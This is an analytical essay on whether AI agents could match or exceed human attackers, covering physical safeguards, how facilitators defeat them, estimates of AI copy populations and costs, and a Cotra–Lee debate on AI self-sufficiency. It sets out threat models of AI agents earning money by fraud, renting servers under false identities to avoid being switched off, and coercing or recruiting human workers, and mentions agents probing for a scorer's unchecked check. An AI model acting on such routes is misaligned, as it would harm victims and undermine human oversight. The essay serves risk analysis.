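The Idaho National Laboratory, which wrecked a generator by computer in 2007, now publishes the *Engineering Controls Database* (2026), a catalogue of safeguards against that kind of attack. These controls act on the physical process or on the algorithms that run it. Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* defines them as design features that remove a route for attack or limit its consequences. They should keep a plant safe even if its digital protections fail. The database explains how to apply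 them, but it doesn't measure how often they have stopped an attack.

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024), a training exercise from the same laboratory, describes an ideal safeguard for a fictional water utility. It would depend on physics and have no network connection, and staff could check it without a computer.

Kenexis' *Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, an article from an engineering consultancy, explains two old devices that fit this description well. In a mechanical overspeed trip, a spring holds a weight to the spinning shaft of a turbine. As the shaft speeds up, the weight pulls outward and stretches the spring, and beyond the safe speed the weight hits a lever that shuts off the steam. In a relief valve, a spring keeps the valve closed against the pressure in a tank or pipe. If the pressure overcomes the spring, the valve opens and releases the contents somewhere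 safe. An intruder can't change the stiffness of either spring from a computer, even with every password in the plant.

Protective devices can prevent expensive damage. Control Engineering's *Pushing machines to the limit* cites an estimate that losing a large steam turbine can cost a plant more than $100 million, including the electricity it would have generated. Kenexis suggests that overspeed and overpressure devices could have prevented most of Stuxnet's damage at Natanz. That is speculative, and Stuxnet also slowed the centrifuges, which an overspeed trip would not have prevented.

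Mechanical safety devices work only while someone keeps them in service. In November 1991, a turbine at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey ran too fast during a test and threw blades through its casing. An operator was holding a lever that disabled the mechanical trip, and the electrically controlled valves that should have shut off the steam had stuck. Designers have also begun to replace mechanical trips with programmable controllers, which an intruder may be able to alter. Intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 had reached programmable safety controllers.

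Even a working trip stops the turbine to prevent damage, and a stoppage may be all the attacker wanted. The water utility in the workbook would accept a stoppage, since it can tolerate losing a pumping station for less than a day but can't afford to replace broken equipment.

A data diode protects a plant's network rather than a single machine. It is hardware that carries signals in only one direction, often through a fibre with a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other. Engineers outside can read the pressure in a pipe, but nobody can send a command back along the fibre.

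A firewall can also block incoming commands, but it does so with software that its administrators can reconfigure. At the Polish wind and solar sites attacked in December 2025, the intruders had administrator privileges on every site's firewall, according to Ginter and colleagues. The same privileges on a diode would not have let them reverse the flow.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries recommend one-way outward links where possible. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) suggests that owners of high-risk plants consider data diodes. It warns that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, and that adding a second diode pointing inward to allow two-way traffic is bad design. A company that operates its machines remotely, as Rio Tinto does, can't rely on outward links alone.

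There is no public count of attacks that data diodes have stopped. The clearest failure of network isolation was at Natanz, where somebody got Stuxnet into a network with no Internet connection.

### Going back to paper

When the computers fail, people can sometimes do the work by hand. In 2025 attackers twice used floods of traffic to disable the Russian systems that track animal products. Ginter and colleagues report that some meat plants switched to printed certificates and kept receiving supplies. Others were too automated to switch, and processing stopped at many plants for several days.

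The NCSC advises plants to test their manual procedures before they need them. It also recommends planning for disconnection from outside networks, which may require a contractor who normally works remotely to come to the site.

Connecting a plant to the Internet can weaken this safeguard. Wright and Lampe's utility plans to control its pumping stations through the Internet because its small staff may have to drive one or two hours to reach one. The utility says its staff will remember how to run the stations by hand. But they will get less practice, because the new system is partly meant to reduce the number of people who have to go there.

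Staff may also need equipment that the attack has ruined. Many plants use control devices that manufacturers no longer make, and keep only a few spares. Ginter and colleagues warn that if an attack disabled most of these devices at once, installing and testing modern replacements could take weeks or months.

### What a facilitator can get past

A facilitator can defeat nearly all of these limits, but some require a much more useful facilitator than others:

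| Limit | Does it depend on judging identity? | How a facilitator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment recall | No, but someone has to recognise the fraud | Withdraw the money first |
| Fixed payment delay | No | Waive it, if he works for the bank |
| Second approver | Often | Approve the payment for a bribe |
| In-person identity check | Yes | Appear with his own documents |
| Notarised signature | Yes | Sign in person, or stamp a false document |
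| Data diode | No | Carry software past it, or connect another cable |
| Mechanical safety device | No | Disable it by hand |
| Manual fallback | No | Obstruct the staff |

Almost anyone with a passport can open a bank account for a thief, but disabling a turbine's trip, the mechanism that shuts it down in an emergency, takes someone who can get into the plant and knows which lever to hold. That person can be at only one plant at a time, so an agent that made a thousand copies of itself would still need a different person at each site.

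Identity checks are also little help against an agent that a company has deployed, because it uses the right account with the company's permission. Suppose such an agent misreads a gauge and raises the pressure in a pipe too far. The control system accepts the command because the login is valid, but the relief valve still opens at the same pressure as it would if an intruder had sent the command.

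## Does the human record overstate or understate what AI agents could do?

Even the best-funded human attackers had a limited supply of skilled people. North Korea has a few thousand remote IT workers, and Russia may have run short of hackers within weeks of invading Ukraine. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI system, so the human record may understate what agents could do where a shortage of labour held attackers back. It may overstate what agents could do where human attackers relied on things that only people have, such as a passport, a relative who could collect cash, or a country that would shelter them.

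### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's thought experiment about hostile workers on another planet needs a planet's worth of workers. He gets them from a short calculation in his Cold Takes essay. He assumes that the first AI able to do any remote job arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

*10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years*

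Whoever trained the AI system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each with the amount of computing power used to train it. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more computers.

He adapted both inputs from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, and both are guesses about a machine that did not exist. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, only 3 million could run. The calculation also assumes that each copy works as well as a skilled person and that the owner of the computers has no better use for them.

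Karnofsky wrote this in 2022. The largest known training run since then, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is 1/2,000 of what he assumed, and by his method it would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a training run would reach his figure around 2030, six years early.

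His method counts only the computing power that trained the system. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from all the AI chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of memory, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. It estimates that today's best agents, running day and night on those chips, could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so that is roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at once. For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, another estimate of the AI population.

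Something like Karnofsky's population could therefore exist within a few years, if companies build data centres fast enough to house the chips. But it would need all the world's new chips, which are split among competing companies. Li and Bye also count only the hours worked, not the quality of the work. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving in about a year, or that so many would be useful outside certain sectors. It still finds his conclusion plausible because, in its view, an AI takeover wouldn't need that many copies.

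Extra copies of an AI agent help more with some tasks than with others. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that running agents in parallel mainly adds speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. It reports that OpenAI researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. But many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

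Much of the crime in the human record is easy to divide among many agents. An attack on thirty companies can become thirty jobs, and investment fraud consists largely of separate conversations with victims, which agents could hold around the clock in the victims' own languages. Better spelling would also have helped the Bangladesh Bank hackers, who lost $20 million after misspelling "foundation" as "fundation."

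### What an agent's work costs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model that could do it. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

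However, the price per completed task has stopped falling, according to Zhu (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence*, an economic study of about 21,000 posted prices. Models that reason before they answer use many more tokens, which has cancelled out the fall in the price per token. Even the price per token, adjusted for quality, only about halved each year. That estimate depends on the choice of tests, and the yearly rate changed by about two-thirds when Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data.

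Both findings can be true because they describe different purchases. A fraudster who only needs convincing emails can buy that ability for less each year. Someone who wants the strongest model to spend days looking for a way into a bank is paying for a lot of reasoning, and may save little or nothing.

The supply of agents is growing quickly too. Raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, so better chips and software account for a good part of the growth in capacity. But demand may grow faster still. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Criminals would then have to outbid legitimate businesses for the most capable models, unless they used stolen accounts.

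### What people have and agents lack

Running more copies of an AI agent doesn't get it a passport. North Korea's remote workers already pay Americans to pass identity checks for them, even though these workers have faces and fingerprints, which AI agents lack.

An agent also depends on chips that somebody else owns. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Two governments could therefore order most of it switched off, whereas American courts cannot have a hacker in North Korea arrested. Knowing which servers to switch off would be harder. Karnofsky points out that customers can usually rent servers without appearing in person, so an AI might rent them by posing as a customer.

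A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Agents' judgement is less reliable than their technical skill. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for clues about a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform. Tests can also miss weaknesses that appear in real work. According to Naam, OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than he had expected from their coding test results. Mediocre work may be enough for fraud, but an intruder who misjudges one alarm can lose months of access.

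Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a hundred impostors each have a 5% chance of giving themselves away in an interview. Employers will catch about five if the impostors are different people with different habits. But if they are copies of one model that share an odd turn of phrase, employers may catch none until somebody notices the phrase, and then catch nearly all of them. The similarity can also help the copies, since a trick that works for one will probably work for the rest.

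Defenders can use agents too, and a bank knows its own systems better than an intruder does. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser by studying fixes that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

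So far there is no sign that ordinary people are worse off. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. They detected no rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and such a poll would miss most attacks on companies.

### How much paid work can a screen reach?

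An agent could also gain resources by doing honest work. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs pay 46% of all wages. By those figures, the average job that can be done from home pays about 45% more than the average job that can't.

The two economists used a government survey of what each occupation involves. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or spent most of their time walking or running. They then counted the people working in the remaining occupations. In 85 other countries, they found that the share of workers in these occupations was lower where incomes were lower.

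Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that just over 5% of Americans had worked from home before the pandemic, and that Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share who could. As a rough check on that bound, a May 2020 survey of American workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and Karel Mertens found about 35% working entirely from home, so the bound was realistic at least in an emergency.

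The 46% is not a forecast of what agents could earn, since those wages are high partly because the skills are scarce, and they would probably fall if millions of agents offered the same work. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, Dingel and Neiman also warn that jobs done at home and jobs done elsewhere probably depend on each other. An accountant can't work from her kitchen for long if nobody repairs the power lines. On the other hand, many of the remaining 63% of jobs include some screen work, and the people who do them often get their instructions on a screen.

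### A hundred times as many false workers

North Korea's false remote workers can illustrate how far extra labour could increase a scheme's income. Suppose there are 3,000 of them, each bringing in the roughly $100,000 a year estimated earlier and holding one job at a time for six months, so that each job yields $50,000. Suppose also that AI agents take over the work and provide enough labour for ten or a hundred times as many jobs.

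Other things would run short before labour did. The limits below are invented, since reliable figures are hard to find:

- Job openings: the scheme can win at most 100,000 suitable remote jobs a year.
- Facilitators: it can find at most 5,000 homes to host employers' laptops, with five laptops in each. The homes in the Texas raids that Greig reported held slightly fewer on average.
- Detection: once the scheme has grown, employers catch impostors after three months instead of six, and each laptop then stands idle for another three while the scheme finds a new job.

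| Yearly revenue | 3,000 jobs at a time | Labour for 30,000 | Labour for 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Limited openings | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Limited homes as well | $0.3 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Faster detection as well | $0.3 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |

With all three limits, multiplying the labour by a hundred brings in about four times the money, no more than multiplying it by ten would. Another 5,000 homes would double the revenue to $2.5 billion, but any more than that would add nothing because the scheme would have run out of openings.

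Most of the labour that agents would save is in applying for jobs. Nisos found a rate of one offer per 2,200 applications. At that rate, filling 50,000 jobs a year would take 110 million applications. Agents could write those easily, but employers might respond by refusing to hire anyone they had not met. The losses would probably be spread less evenly over time than the table implies, because one shared mistake could expose thousands of copies in a week.

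This ceiling depends on someone having to host the employer's laptop. Stealing cryptocurrency from a wallet or gaining a volunteer project's trust, as Jia Tan did, requires no such host, so adding more copies of an agent might keep helping for longer.

### Surviving without people

Being able to do harm doesn't mean being able to gain resources. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage but earned its makers almost nothing, while the thieves who robbed Bybit took $1.5 billion without shutting down any factories. Running many copies of an agent at high speed probably adds most to the power to do harm, since destructive commands seldom require a signature. It adds less to the power to gain resources, because jobs, bank accounts and property usually require somebody's identity. Alone, it adds almost nothing to the power to survive without people, which depends on mines, power stations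 and factories.

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might gain that last power in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published by the magazine Asterisk. They use Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, such systems would keep the power stations running, repair what broke, and go on mining quartz and turning it into new chips.

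Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do, in which case better AI could quickly make many of them useful. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is still hard for a robot.

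Lee also worries about repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is hardly worth buying, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and he expected to see them everywhere, but that still hasn't happened. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, he expects that making enough cheap, repairable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

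Cotra asks whether they should simply extrapolate once production of good enough robots starts doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably but says reliability improves less predictably. Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which far more intelligent systems design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, though it might take decades.

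Workers also have tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI will become good enough at trial and error to rediscover it. The agent at Genentech that mistook foaming samples for a software bug did not yet have this kind of knowledge.

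AI might stop needing skilled people well before it stops needing human physical labor. Cotra raises the possibility of unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee thinks a whole society could in theory run this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of such workers. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because robots may do 99% of a job and still need someone on site for the rest, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies ore the AI needs.

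The human record gives Lee some support here. Remote handlers have persuaded strangers to burn a warehouse or host a laptop, but none is known to have kept thousands of strangers working for years to maintain mines and power lines.

Cotra wants someone to work out how many people today's AI systems need and to track how that number changes. She cares about the number because an AI might be able to coerce or recruit a few hundred or a few thousand people. She guesses that it is tens of millions today, and Lee agreed.
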